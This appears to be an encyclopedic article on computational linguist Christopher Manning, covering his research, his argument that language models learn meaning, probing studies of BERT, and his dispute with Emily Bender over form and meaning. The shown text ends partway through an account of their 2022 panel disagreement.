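# Christopher Manning on whether language models understand, and on existential risk from AI

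## Manning's research and the two theories of meaning

Christopher Manning is a computational linguist at Stanford University and one of the most cited researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. He has taken a side in two public arguments about AI. The first is whether language models, neural networks that learn to predict next or missing words in text, understand any of that text. Manning holds that they learn meaning, though incompletely, while Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, holds that text alone cannot teach meaning. The second is whether AI poses an existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future. Manning rejects the claim that it does.

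Manning came to computing through linguistics. As an undergraduate at the Australian National University in the 1980s, he was coming to believe that computers should learn grammar from examples instead of hand-written rules, as he recalls in Stanford Engineering's *Laying the foundation for today's generative AI*. He earned a doctorate in syntax at Stanford in 1994 and worked on the side at Xerox PARC, where a couple of million words of newspaper text or parliamentary proceedings, shipped on magnetic tape, counted as a large collection. He then held posts at Carnegie Mellon and Sydney before returning to Stanford in 1999. That year he and Hinrich Schütze published *Foundations of Statistical Natural Language Processing*, a standard textbook on the counting methods that had by then replaced hand-written rules. In 2008 he published a second textbook, on information retrieval, with Schütze and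 Prabhakar Raghavan. Around 2010 he switched to neural networks, despite what his Stanford colleague Percy Liang remembers as "fierce resistance" in the field.

In 2026 Manning is the Thomas M. Siebel Professor in Machine Learning at Stanford, in the departments of linguistics and computer science, and a Senior Fellow of the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which he co-founded. These titles come from Stanford NLP Group's *Christopher Manning*, the home page he maintains and last changed in June 2026. Some other pages are out of date. Stanford HAI's *Christopher Manning* lists him as the institute's Associate Director, and AIX Ventures' *Meet The Team* lists him as director of the Stanford AI Laboratory, a job he held from 2018 to 2025 according to Stanford NLP Group's *Bios for Christopher Manning*.

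Manning is an investment partner at AIX Ventures, a venture capital firm that backs AI start-ups. He also works with Moonlake AI, a start-up that builds interactive simulated worlds. Fan-yun Sun and Sharon Lee founded it, but the host of an April 2026 interview, Latent Space's *Moonlake*, introduced Sun and Manning as its "two leads". AIX Ventures was among the lead investors in Moonlake's $28 million seed round, according to de la Maza's *Moonlake AI Secures $28M Seed Funding*. Bender has cited his commercial interest as a point against him. Since October 2026, Manning has also been one of three commissioners on South Australia's royal commission into AI. The other members include a former judge, according to The Queenslander's *Former judge selected as nation-first AI probe boots up* (2026), and the final report is due by July 2027, according to Xinhua's *South Australia announces major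 inquiry into AI* (2026).

### Learning by guessing words

Word prediction is much older than the current models. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, explored it in 1948, and Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM gave the "language model" its modern definition in 1975, for uses such as speech recognition and spelling correction. Early models of this kind counted which words follow which, and nobody saw them as a route to artificial intelligence. In an example from Manning's lecture slides, a typist writes "versatile acress whose", where "acress" could be a misspelling of "actress" or "across". In the counts, "whose" follows "actress" with a probability of 0.0043 and "across" with a probability of 0.000026, so the program picks "actress".

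Around 2018, language models began to use more of the text surrounding a word and to learn from much more text. Their training is self-supervised, which means that the correct answers come from the text itself and no human has to label it. For some models, a program hides a word in an existing sentence, and the model's guess is checked against the hidden word. Other models guess each next word from the words before it.

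The model represents every word as a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The dominant design, the transformer, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network computes three more vectors for each position, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at all the others and gives closer matches more weight. The new vector for that position is mostly an average of the values, using these weights. This operation, called attention, lets a word at the end of a sentence affect the vector of a word at the beginning. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the gap to assign a probability to every word in the vocabulary. If the right word got a low probability, the training procedure works backwards through the network to find how a small change to each internal number would have raised that probability,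 then adjusts all the numbers slightly in that direction. It repeats this process billions of times, with a new gap each time.

Manning (2022), in *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning*, concedes that predicting missing words sounds like "a kind of humorless Mad Libs". He nevertheless calls the task universal, because every kind of knowledge about language or the world helps with it. Completing "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table" with "are" rather than "is" is easier for a model that knows the verb agrees with "keys", not the nearer noun. Completing "Critics found the film slow and ___" takes a sense of connotation, since "slow" is a complaint here and another complaint probably follows. Completing "The capital of Australia is ___" takes factual knowledge. Training a model to predict words well therefore encourages it to learn grammar, connotation and facts.

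That argument is about incentives and doesn't show what a given model learns. A network might fill many gaps correctly from shallow cues, as the spelling corrector did. It also needs a lot of training text. In his conversation with Stanford Engineering, Manning compared a child's exposure to perhaps 50 million words with the trillions used to train the largest models, and concluded that "somehow, humans are still smarter".

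### What "laptop" means

Whether any of this amounts to learning meaning depends on what meaning is, and here two theories compete.

On the denotational theory, an expression means the things or situations in the world that it describes. "Laptop" means the set of all laptops or, equivalently, a function that is true of laptops and false of everything else, which logicians write as λx.laptop(x). The theory's strength is that it extends to whole sentences. In his slides *History of Natural Language Processing*, Manning works through "The red apple is on the table" piece by piece. "Red" narrows the set of apples to the red ones, written λx(apple(x) ∧ red(x)). "The" picks out the one such apple. "On" is a relation between two things, and the sentence is true if the apple stands in that relation to the table. Manning describes this as the dominant approach in linguistics and the philosophy of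 language, and for programming languages too.

The distributional theory describes a word's meaning in terms of the contexts in which it appears. Its slogan comes from the British linguist J. R. Firth, who wrote in 1957: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Manning illustrates the theory with two snippets of text about laptops. In one, the word appears near "web browser", "tablets" and "smart phones", and in the other, near "download" and "home computers". Many such snippets together form a profile of the word that resembles the profile of "tablet" and not at all that of "apple". GloVe, a method that Manning published with Jeffrey Pennington and Richard Socher in 2014, turns these profiles into vectors. It adjusts the vectors until the dot product of two word vectors, plus a correction for how common each word is, is close to the logarithm of the number of times the two words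 occur near each other. As a result, words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors.

Both theories have well-known problems. Neither unicorns nor dragons exist, so "unicorn" and "dragon" describe the same empty set, and a denotational theorist has to consider possible situations as well as actual ones to tell the words apart. A distributional theorist has trouble distinguishing "hot" from "cold", which have opposite meanings but appear in much the same sentences.

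Form is the observable part of language, such as letters, sounds or signs, without what they mean. Grounding is a link between words and something outside language, such as perception or action. A model trained only on text has been given form but has no grounding of its own. If "laptop" means the actual laptops in the world, the model has never encountered what it would need to know, but if the word's meaning lies in the contexts where it is used, the model has encountered more of that meaning than any person has. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of theory, before anyone runs an experiment. Manning's own account of meaning, in the 2022 essay, draws on both theories.

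### Grammar inside BERT

Experiments can still settle the narrower question of whether guessing words gives a model anything more abstract than a record of which words appear near each other. Manning's group tested this on grammar, mainly using BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 and trained on about 3.3 billion words. The larger version of BERT has some 340 million internal numbers, or parameters. Models with hundreds of times as many were in use within a few years.

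John Hewitt and Manning, in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019), asked whether a sentence's grammatical tree could be recovered from BERT's vectors. In such a tree, every word except the root is linked to a parent word. In the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "store" and "was" are adjacent, so someone who looked only at neighbouring words would wrongly conclude that the store, not the chef, was out of food. In the tree, "was" is one link from "chef" but four links from "store", on a path through "chef", "ran" and "to".

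A probe is a simple model that learns to read a chosen property off another model's internal states. Hewitt and Manning's works on distances:

1. Run sentences through BERT, whose parameters stay fixed, and take the vector h of each word at one chosen layer. The sentences come from a collection of newspaper text for which linguists have already drawn the trees.
2. For each pair of words i and j in a sentence, count the links between them in the linguists' tree.
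3. Find a single matrix B, the same for all sentences, for which the squared distance ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² comes as close as possible to that count. The matrix amounts to an angle from which to look at the vectors.
4. Take new sentences, compute the squared distances between all the words, and join the words up by the set of links with the smallest total length (a minimum spanning tree). Compare the result with the linguists' tree.

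The distances show which words are linked in the tree, but not which word in each pair depends on the other. To determine that, Hewitt and Manning fitted another matrix that transforms each word's vector so that its squared length approximates the word's depth in the tree. The root is the word with the smallest depth.

They ran the same procedure on ELMo, another language model of the time, and on several baselines that could not have learned grammar from context.

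| Source of the tree | Correct links (%) | Correct root (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each word joined to the next | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's input vectors, before any context | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| The same vectors, averaged with their neighbours | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| The same vectors, after an untrained network | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |

The most important comparison is with the untrained network. It mixes information between words much as a trained network does, but its parameters are random, so nothing the probe finds there comes from learning to predict words. BERT scores almost 23 points higher. The probe also needed few dimensions. BERT-large's vectors have 1,024, but Hewitt and Manning found that accuracy stopped improving once B kept somewhere between 64 and 128 of them.

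Because the probe trains on trees that linguists drew, it may have learned the grammar itself and used BERT only to identify the words in the sentence. The table gives this objection some support, since even a model with random parameters got the probe eleven points above the simple chain of neighbours. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Percy Liang addressed the problem by giving probes a second task, the control, which has no linguistic content. Each word in the vocabulary gets a fixed random label, and the probe has to predict the labels. No language model can have learned them, so a probe that does well has memorised them. A good probe should therefore do well on the real task and badly on the control. For parts of speech, with ELMo's vectors, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A somewhat larger probe, with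 one hidden layer, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising.

This helps Hewitt and Manning's case, since their probe is also a linear map, though Hewitt and Liang did not put that particular probe through a control task. Some doubt remains, however. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), Rowan Hall Maudslay and Ryan Cotterell tested probes on sentences like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", which are grammatical but made of invented words. All the probes did worse. They still beat the baselines in most cases, but for one probe BERT's lead shrank by 53%. Some of what had looked like grammar was evidently information about which words plausibly go together. The 2019 result therefore seems to be smaller than first reported, but in the same direction.

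In *Emergent linguistic structure in artificial neural networks trained by self-supervision* (2020), Manning, Kevin Clark, Hewitt and colleagues also gathered evidence without trained probes, by looking directly at BERT's attention weights. The smaller version of BERT has 144 attention heads, units that each compute their own set of weights, and the researchers checked which word got the most weight in each head. One head gave the most weight to the verb 86.8% of the time when starting from the verb's direct object, while the best rule based on a fixed distance, such as "look two words back", was right 40.0% of the time. Another head linked "the" or "a" to its noun in 94.3% of cases, against 51.7% for the best such rule. A third linked words such as "she" to an earlier mention of the same person or thing with 65% accuracy, not far below the 69% of a program hand-built for the task. Nobody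 had trained the heads to find these relations. The researchers did choose the best of the 144 heads for each relation, which inflates the numbers a little, and no single head recovered the whole tree.

Bender could accept all of these figures, because a grammatical tree describes how words combine, and a model could represent every tree perfectly without knowing what a chef is. The results count against the cruder view that a model trained to predict words learns only which words tend to appear near each other.

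They also leave open whether the network uses the information it contains. Testing this requires changing the network's internal state and observing the output. In 2021, Mycal Tucker, Peng Qian and Roger Levy altered BERT's vectors until a probe decoded a different tree from them, and in some versions of the model the predictions changed to match. By 2025, researchers could do this with facts in a commercial model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found that it formed an internal representation of Texas before answering "Austin". When they replaced that representation with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

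## His argument that language models learn meaning

Manning published his account of meaning in the spring 2022 issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, some months before ChatGPT appeared. Most of the essay is a history of natural language processing. Towards the end, Manning raises a doubt about the systems he has just praised: they may be "very elaborate rewriting systems, bereft of meaning". His answer is only a few paragraphs long and amounts to a short deductive argument:

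1. Meaning comes in degrees. People often understand an expression only in part.
2. Meaning arises from understanding a network of connections between a linguistic form and other things. These may be objects in the world or other linguistic forms, and a denser network gives a better sense of the meaning.
3. Language models learn such connections from text.
4. Therefore language models learn meanings.

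If meaning comes in degrees, a system can understand a word without understanding it completely. The definition also covers both of the older theories, because the connections of the word "laptop" include the laptops that interest a denotational theorist and the sentences in which the word occurs. As evidence that models learn connections, Manning cites his group's work on grammar inside BERT and the facts that models learn from encyclopedias, such as Abraham Lincoln's birth in Kentucky in 1809. Given the definition, he writes, "there can be no doubt" that the models learn meanings.

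He immediately concedes that what the models learn about words and the world is often "very incomplete", and that they badly need sensory data to fill the gaps. In his view, text was merely the most accessible material to start with. He thought the most promising direction was to train models on other sensory data as well, and his example was DALL·E, which had learned from paired images and text to draw pictures from new descriptions.

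### Four ways to know what a shehnai is

The essay's main example is the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Manning imagines people who have encountered the word or the instrument in different ways.

| Contact with the shehnai | What the person knows |
|---|---|
| Has held one | Its shape, size and feel |
| Has also heard one played | All of that, and its sound |
| Has only heard that it is like a traditional Indian oboe | It comes from India, uses a reed and makes music. A fuller description adds holes like a recorder's, multiple reeds and a flared end |
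| Has only read two sentences from a novel | It is some kind of pipe. Players sit at the entrance to a house from a week before a wedding, the groom's family expects them, and one listener dislikes the instrument's "wail" |

The sentences come from Anuradha Roy's *An Atlas of Impossible Longing*. Someone who has only read them knows less about shehnais in most respects than someone who has held one, and could not say how heavy a shehnai is or where the fingers go. But the person who has held one may not know that shehnais have anything to do with weddings. In that case each knows something the other doesn't, so their knowledge can't be ranked on a single scale. A language model is in the reader's position. If the example is right, a model's grasp of a word can include things that a person who has handled the object doesn't know.

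A denotational theorist can accept all this and still object that the wedding custom is a fact about shehnais, not part of the meaning of "shehnai". Someone who learns where Lincoln was born learns something about Lincoln, but hardly anything more about what his name means. Manning speaks of word meanings and knowledge of the world as separate things, but his definition gives no way to tell which connections are part of a word's meaning and which are knowledge of the world.

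### What supports the definition

Manning's conclusion follows almost directly from his definition. If links between words count as meaning, and models learn such links, then models learn meaning. Those who think meaning requires a relation to something outside language, as Bender (2024) does, will reject the definition. Manning introduces it with "I suggest", but a few sentences later he expresses no doubt about the conclusion, even though his argument is only as secure as the definition.

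The shehnai example is most of the support Manning offers for his view, and it fits the way people talk about understanding. Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein, in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* (2022), arrived at similar premises from work in philosophy and education. They hold that understanding concerns how one thing relates to others, and note that teachers routinely speak of levels of understanding. But they add that a person can understand something new only if they already have suitable concepts to connect it to.

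The novel's reader easily meets that condition. She knows what a pipe is, has heard something wail and has probably been to a wedding, and the two sentences connect a new word to this background. A model trained only on text has no such background, and it learned "pipe", "wail" and "wedding" the same way it learned "shehnai". The example therefore shows that text can extend the understanding of someone who already has a good deal of it, which is a weaker claim than the one Manning needs.

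The definition has another gap. A printed thesaurus contains a dense network of connections between words, but nobody thinks it understands them. Manning can exclude the thesaurus because he requires an *understanding* of the network, but that makes his definition circular. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) gives a more exact criterion. It says a model understands a language if it can work out relations of meaning between expressions, such as whether two sentences are equivalent. One procedure turns each expression into a representation based on the training text, and another must decide whether the relation holds from the two representations alone. A thesaurus can't do this for sentences that aren't in it.

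A related objection is that a language model only models its corpus, the particular text it learned from. *Modelling Language* (2024) responds by contrasting a model with a JPEG file. A JPEG is designed to reproduce one picture, whereas a language model is trained to learn patterns that carry over to new text, including the conventions of the public language. That seems right, and it helps Manning's argument, which depends on models learning connections that hold in the language as a whole.

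Not every connection in the data is of that sort. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a test of reasoning on which BERT came close to human scores. One item argues that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The model must then choose the statement that fits the argument: that grand theft auto is a felony, or that it is not. Researchers found that words such as "not" in the statements helped predict the right answer. When they altered the test to remove these cues, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of guessing. The connection it had learned between words had nothing to do with felonies. Manning's definition would need a way to exclude cases like this, and the essay does not provide one.

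### Whether words alone reach the world

An older objection is that even if every connection in the network is right, each one leads only to another word. "Shehnai" leads to "oboe", "oboe" to "reed" and "reed" to "grass". Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of "tickle". Understanding it means connecting the word with a sensation, which a language model has never had. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) makes the same case about "red", which people learn from red things and not from a definition.

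One reply is that nothing is missing. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), the meaning of an expression is "nothing other than the set of relations to other expressions". That removes the problem, but it leaves actual tickles out of the meaning of "tickle". Manning avoids this because his definition counts objects too.

A better reply is that the text was written by people who had been tickled and had seen red things, and the patterns in their sentences depend partly on those experiences. A model trained on those sentences is linked to the world through the people who wrote them. People rely on such links all the time. For example, anyone who has read about Lincoln can talk about him, though nobody alive has met him.

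In a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, a scientist named Mary learns everything there is to read about colour inside a black-and-white room, then opens the door and sees red for the first time. *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) uses her to argue that a language model learns only what people have written about colour. But even before she opens the door, Mary can say which fruits are red, explain how wavelength relates to colour and correct a colleague's mistake. It would be strange to claim that "red" means nothing to her. She has part of the meaning and lacks another part, and Manning says the same about the models.

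The comparison with Mary still makes language models seem better off than they are. Mary has seen black, white and grey, and she has handled objects, so only her colour words lack a basis in experience. A model trained only on text lacks that basis for every word. The main question is whether indirect links can support a whole vocabulary rather than just a few words, and specialists were about evenly split on it when Manning wrote. In a 2022 survey of 480 researchers in the field, which Mitchell and Krakauer cite, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language "in some non-trivial sense".

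Some of the disagreement disappears once two abilities are distinguished. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) separate inferential competence, which covers definitions, paraphrase, translation and deduction, from the ability to connect words with things. Manning's argument is convincing about inferential competence but establishes much less about connecting words with things, as he more or less admits in his concession about sensory data.

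Jared Moore, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agrees in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (2022) that models can learn meaning, but argues that text leaves too much of it unspecified. He predicted that even a model given still images as well as text would struggle if someone pointed at a block in a tower and asked whether removing it would bring the tower down. Moore concludes that to "sorta" understand is not to understand. On this point, he and Manning differ mainly over when partial understanding counts as understanding. Moore also counts Manning among those who judge understanding by reliable behaviour and think that a system's internals don't matter. This describes Manning poorly, because he had spent years studying the internals of BERT.

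### From networks to use

In *NLP, linguistics, and philosophy*, a Stanford lecture from spring 2024, Manning (2024) still says that meaning comes from the connections between words and other things. He now allows that the real world is "in some sense privileged", but adds that virtual worlds and language itself can also ground meaning.

In the autumn he gave the opening keynote at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), where he explained meaning in terms of use rather than a network. Manning (2024), in *Meaning and Intelligence in Language Models*, describes understanding as an appreciation of appropriate and inappropriate ways to use language in a visual, textual, conversational or social context. He takes this use theory of meaning from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that in most cases the meaning of a word "is its use in the language". Manning also returns to the example of the shehnai,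 now saying that hearing it resembles an oboe gives a person "a reasonable approximation of appropriate contexts of use".

This improves on the 2022 version. A thesaurus doesn't use words, so it no longer poses a problem, and people can check whether a model uses a word appropriately. But much of the use of language consists of doing things. In one of Wittgenstein's own examples, a builder calls out "Slab!" and an assistant has to bring one. Someone who could discuss shehnais for an hour but brought back a clarinet when asked to fetch one would have mastered only some of the word's uses. The incompleteness that Manning conceded in 2022 therefore remains under the new theory.

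Manning also makes a new argument in the keynote, against the view that meaning requires contact with the world. On that view, a model trained only on text lacks meaning, while a similar model that also takes in images has it. Manning finds this hard to believe. He says it gives certain kinds of sensory evidence a special status, although everything ends up as electrical signals in the brain.

This works well as an argument against a sharp boundary. It is hard to see why a model with no grasp of "horse" would suddenly gain one when a few photographs are added to its training data. But the remark about electrical signals proves less than it seems to, because photographs and sentences can carry different information even though both reach a computer as numbers. Light reflected from a horse produces the photograph regardless of what anyone believes or says about horses, whereas a sentence about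 a horse depends on a writer, who may be mistaken or making it up. Manning grants that the real world is privileged "in some sense" but doesn't explain what that sense is.

The second half of the keynote, on software that operates websites, illustrates what text leaves out. A language model may understand a request to cancel a shampoo subscription on Amazon but lack information about where on the site to do it. Manning's group let a model explore websites, had a model describe what each series of clicks had achieved, and kept the sensible pairs of clicks and descriptions as training examples. A small model, Llama-8b, completed 1% of the tasks on a set of imitation websites before this training and 7.2% after training on 650 examples. Knowledge of language helped guide the exploration, but the model had to use the websites to learn the rest.

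### Language, vision and world models in 2026

His work with Moonlake on world models also concerns acting in an environment. According to an issue brief from Stanford HAI, the idea of a world model goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality in which they try out actions before taking them. In the April 2026 interview with Latent Space, Manning said that a system has a world model only if it can predict what an action will change. He said that predicting the next frame of a video is fairly easy, but predicting the consequences of an action minutes later takes a more abstract description of the scene.

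Language provides descriptions of that kind. Two words are enough to call someone a condescending professor, but a system that started from pixels would need vast amounts of data and processing to reach the same judgement. Manning bet that one could get by with "five orders of magnitude less data".

He contrasted this with the view of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who has raised $1 billion for his own company in the field. Manning said that LeCun "has never appreciated the power of language" and regards it as a low-bandwidth channel between people, far inferior to vision. In 2022 LeCun and Jacob Browning wrote that models trained on text were "doomed to a shallow understanding", a phrase that Mitchell and Krakauer quote.

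Arguing against LeCun in 2026, Manning brought up chimpanzees, as he had in the opening paragraph of his 2022 essay. Chimpanzees see well, plan, make simple tools and have better short-term memory than people, so something else must explain why humans are so far ahead, and he thinks it is language. In 2022 he said language mattered because it networks human brains and lets knowledge build up across generations. In 2026 he instead called it a "cognitive tool", a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, because it gives a single mind a level of symbols to reason with. Mathematics and programming languages are tools of the same kind. Manning had already moved toward this view in his 2024 Stanford lecture, where he used Wilhelm von Humboldt's idea that language does more than express finished thoughts.

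The argument from chimpanzees shows what language adds to an animal that can already see, remember and plan. A model trained on text has language but is not such an animal, so the comparison does not directly support the claim that the model understands. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, also calls language a singular tool for human thinking, but points out that young children learn about the world before they can talk. Tenenbaum would use language models to model language use and join them to separate models of the thinking that comes before language.

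LeCun argues that a system that produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time can never have a single consistent model of the world. Manning replied that only the output is sequential. The weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are all in place at once, and he considers it "plausible" that they could be the basis of a world model.

This answers LeCun's objection in principle, but weights that are all present at once may still encode an inconsistent picture. In September 2025 Quanta Magazine described a language model that could navigate Manhattan, but whose performance collapsed when researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random. A consistent map would have let it find another way, so it seems to have relied on a patchwork of local guesses. It failed by Manning's own standard because it could not work out how a change to the streets would affect its route.

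He was much more critical of vision. In models that combine images and text, he said, language does "90% of the work and the vision barely works". He recalled earlier systems that always answered two when asked how many people were sitting at a table. Video generators produce beautiful scenes, but in his view "there isn't spatial understanding behind it". The 90% figure is a spoken estimate, unsupported by measurement. Moonlake's approach depends on his being right about vision's weakness.

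This diagnosis led Manning to a different remedy. In 2022 he thought models needed more kinds of sensory data. Four years later he wanted a symbolic layer between the pixels and the reasoning, to record what the objects in a scene are and how they affect one another. He had argued for this in March 2026 in *Towards Efficient World Models*, written with Fan-yun Sun of Moonlake and Ian Goodfellow, an adviser to the company. They observe that people with all sorts of sensory limitations manage almost everything in life, and that a few words about a car's squealing tyres are often enough to understand a situation and plan. This view gives missing sensory detail less weight than the *Daedalus* essay did. Other papers have also proposed combining symbols with continuous data, including *Critiques of World Models* (2025).

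This is partly a return to an older position for Manning. In February 2018, months before BERT, he debated LeCun at Stanford on how much structure researchers should build into neural networks. Manning called structure a "necessary good" and LeCun called it a "necessary evil", according to See (2018), who moderated. Manning also complained that huge amounts of data and computing power had "perverted the field" of computational linguistics by rewarding simple, inefficient systems. In his 2022 essay, he praises models that came out of that approach. When the *Latent Space* host suggested in 2026 that his thesis was now structure instead of scale, Manning answered that "scale is good too".

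## His dispute with Emily Bender

Manning's 2022 essay was partly a reply to a paper that grew out of an argument on Twitter. *To Dissect an Octopus*, a critique by the researcher Julian Michael, recounts how a 2018 blog post set off a long exchange about whether a system can learn meaning from text alone. Bender kept having the same argument, so her colleague Alexander Koller, of Saarland University, suggested a peer-reviewed paper to end it. She told Quanta Magazine (2025) that the paper "did not put an end to it."

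In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system that learns only from form has "a priori no way to learn meaning". They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I between linguistic expressions and communicative intents, which are whatever speakers want to get across. M contains every pair (e, i) in which speakers can use the expression e to evoke the intent i, and understanding means getting from e to i.

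Conventional meaning lies between form and intent, and is the part that stays the same whenever people use an expression. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the conventions of English link the phrase only to the emperor. The listener has to work out that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside the coat. Bender and Koller claim that a system trained on form can learn neither the conventional meaning nor the intent, because both connect words to something missing from its training data.

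### The octopus and the bear

They illustrate this with a story in which two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A hyperintelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but is very good at detecting statistical patterns.

1. O listens until it can predict B's replies with great accuracy. It also notices which words occur in similar contexts.
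2. Feeling lonely, O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, since its purpose is mainly social and the replies only have to be coherent.
3. A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. But B often said "Cool idea, great job!" when A wrote about similar things, so O sends that. A may be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply.
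4. A bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has no idea what she is talking about and can't help.

Bender and Koller then put GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, in the octopus's place. When they described the bear and the sticks and asked what to do, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" They also tried a longer prompt in which a survivalist starts to give advice, and one of the five continuations recommended punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. Asked five times to complete "Three plus five equals", GPT-2 answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They judged the problem to be beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning a model trained only to predict text.

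This was already wrong when they presented the paper in July 2020. In May, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI had reported that GPT-3, which had learned only by predicting text, got two-digit additions right 100% of the time after seeing a few examples in its prompt. The bear example later failed too. In May 2023 a student in Bender's University of Washington course, *Linguistic semantics and NLP*, remarked in the reading questions that GPT-4 "definitely outputs more appropriate responses for the bear situation". GPT-4 is a weaker counterexample than GPT-3 because OpenAI had also trained it on images and on people's ratings of its answers, and Bender and Koller allow that data beyond plain text could teach a model some meaning.

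### What the conclusion rests on

Bender and Koller's paper makes a claim about meaning and a prediction about behaviour. The prediction is that if a system is trained on form, its lack of understanding will eventually show in its behaviour. GPT-3's arithmetic is evidence against this. But no performance could show that a model had learned meaning from text if we reason as Bender and Koller do about translation. They discuss systems that learn from separate texts in two languages, without any translated examples. They write that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, the surprising consequence would be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

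According to *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023), Bender and Koller's conclusion holds "by definition". This is nearly right, since their definition places intents outside the text. But people often work out things they can't observe, as astronomers do when they use starlight to infer what a star is made of. Bender and Koller therefore also need the premise that text carries too little evidence of what its writers meant. Their octopus thought experiment is meant to make this premise plausible, but the octopus has read only the chat of two islanders, whereas a language model's training data include survival guides and encyclopedia articles about bears.

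Bender and Koller answer that the amount of text is irrelevant. People constantly have new things to say, so the octopus in their thought experiment would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This would be a serious problem for a lookup table, but much less of one for a network that learns patterns and applies them to new sentences, as BERT did with grammar.

Manning's argument depends on its definition in the same way. According to *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021), text is obviously enough for structural knowledge of a language but not for acting in the world, so the answer depends on which definition is chosen. The paper adds that an octopus that joins a conversation out of loneliness must already have some concept of communication and a desire for it. If so, the octopus starts with more than a language model does, and the story in one respect overstates what the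 models have.

Bender and Koller define understanding as retrieving the intent from an expression, which also has an awkward consequence. Suppose someone types "it's freezing in here" and a chatbot suggests closing the window. The chatbot appears to have worked out what the person wanted from the words. Bender can reply that it has only produced more form, and that the person supplies the meaning, as A did with the catapult. But then no written answer could be evidence of understanding, and only a test outside language would do, such as picking out the right object or building the catapult.

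### Parrots, an essay and a panel

In 2021 Bender coined the phrase "stochastic parrot", which made her position famous. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which she wrote with Timnit Gebru and others, describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together" linguistic forms from its training data "without any reference to meaning". Most of the paper is about other matters, including energy use, bias and training sets too large for anyone to inspect. Gebru and another co-author, Margaret Mitchell, led Google's Ethical AI team, and both lost their jobs in the conflict over the paper.

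The words "without any reference to meaning" restate the conclusion of the octopus paper. "Haphazardly" is a claim about how the models work, and it fits the evidence badly. In Anthropic's experiment with state capitals, Claude's answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento" when researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California. A system that stitched phrases together haphazardly would not have made that switch.

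Manning replied briefly in the spring of 2022, in *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* (Manning 2022). He mentions the view that distributional semantics is not a theory of meaning, "just a regurgitation of distributional or syntactic facts", and cites Bender and Koller in a note. He writes "I would disagree" and then gives his own account of meaning as a network of connections. He does not discuss the octopus example or communicative intent.

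Bender and Koller had already dealt with part of this reply. They cite Hewitt and Manning's probe as evidence of the kind of structure a model can learn from form, and argue that equating such structure with meaning ignores what language is for. They also write that, contrary to a common reading, when Wittgenstein linked meaning to use he meant what people do with language in the real world, not how words are distributed in a collection of texts. Manning's essay treats "distributional semantics" and "use theory of meaning" as two names for one theory. Bender and Koller read Wittgenstein more accurately on this point, since the builder in his example shouts "Slab!" to get a slab. In his 2024 version, Manning refers to appropriate use in social and visual contexts, which is closer to their reading.

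Bender and Manning appeared on a panel together on 12 July 2022 in Seattle, at the conference of the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (NAACL). The panel, *The Place of Linguistics and Symbolic Structures*, also included Dilek Hakkani-Tür of Amazon and Chitta Baral of Arizona State University, according to NAACL (2022). In *NAACL 2022*, Arora (2022), who was in the audience, recalled a "somewhat terse back-and-forth" between Bender and Manning. *You Are Not a Parrot*, Weil's (2023) profile of Bender in *New York* magazine, gives the fullest account. Weil doesn't name the conference, but the month and the speakers match.

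They disagreed first about how children learn language. Bender said that children learn it in their relationships with caregivers. Manning said that their learning is self-supervised, like a language model's. Bender has a good deal of evidence on her side, much of it in the 2020 paper:

- Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German from it.
- Infants learning English came to distinguish the sounds of Mandarin after brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not after Mandarin television or radio.
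- Toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new word from someone who was attending to the same object, but not from someone speaking behind a screen.

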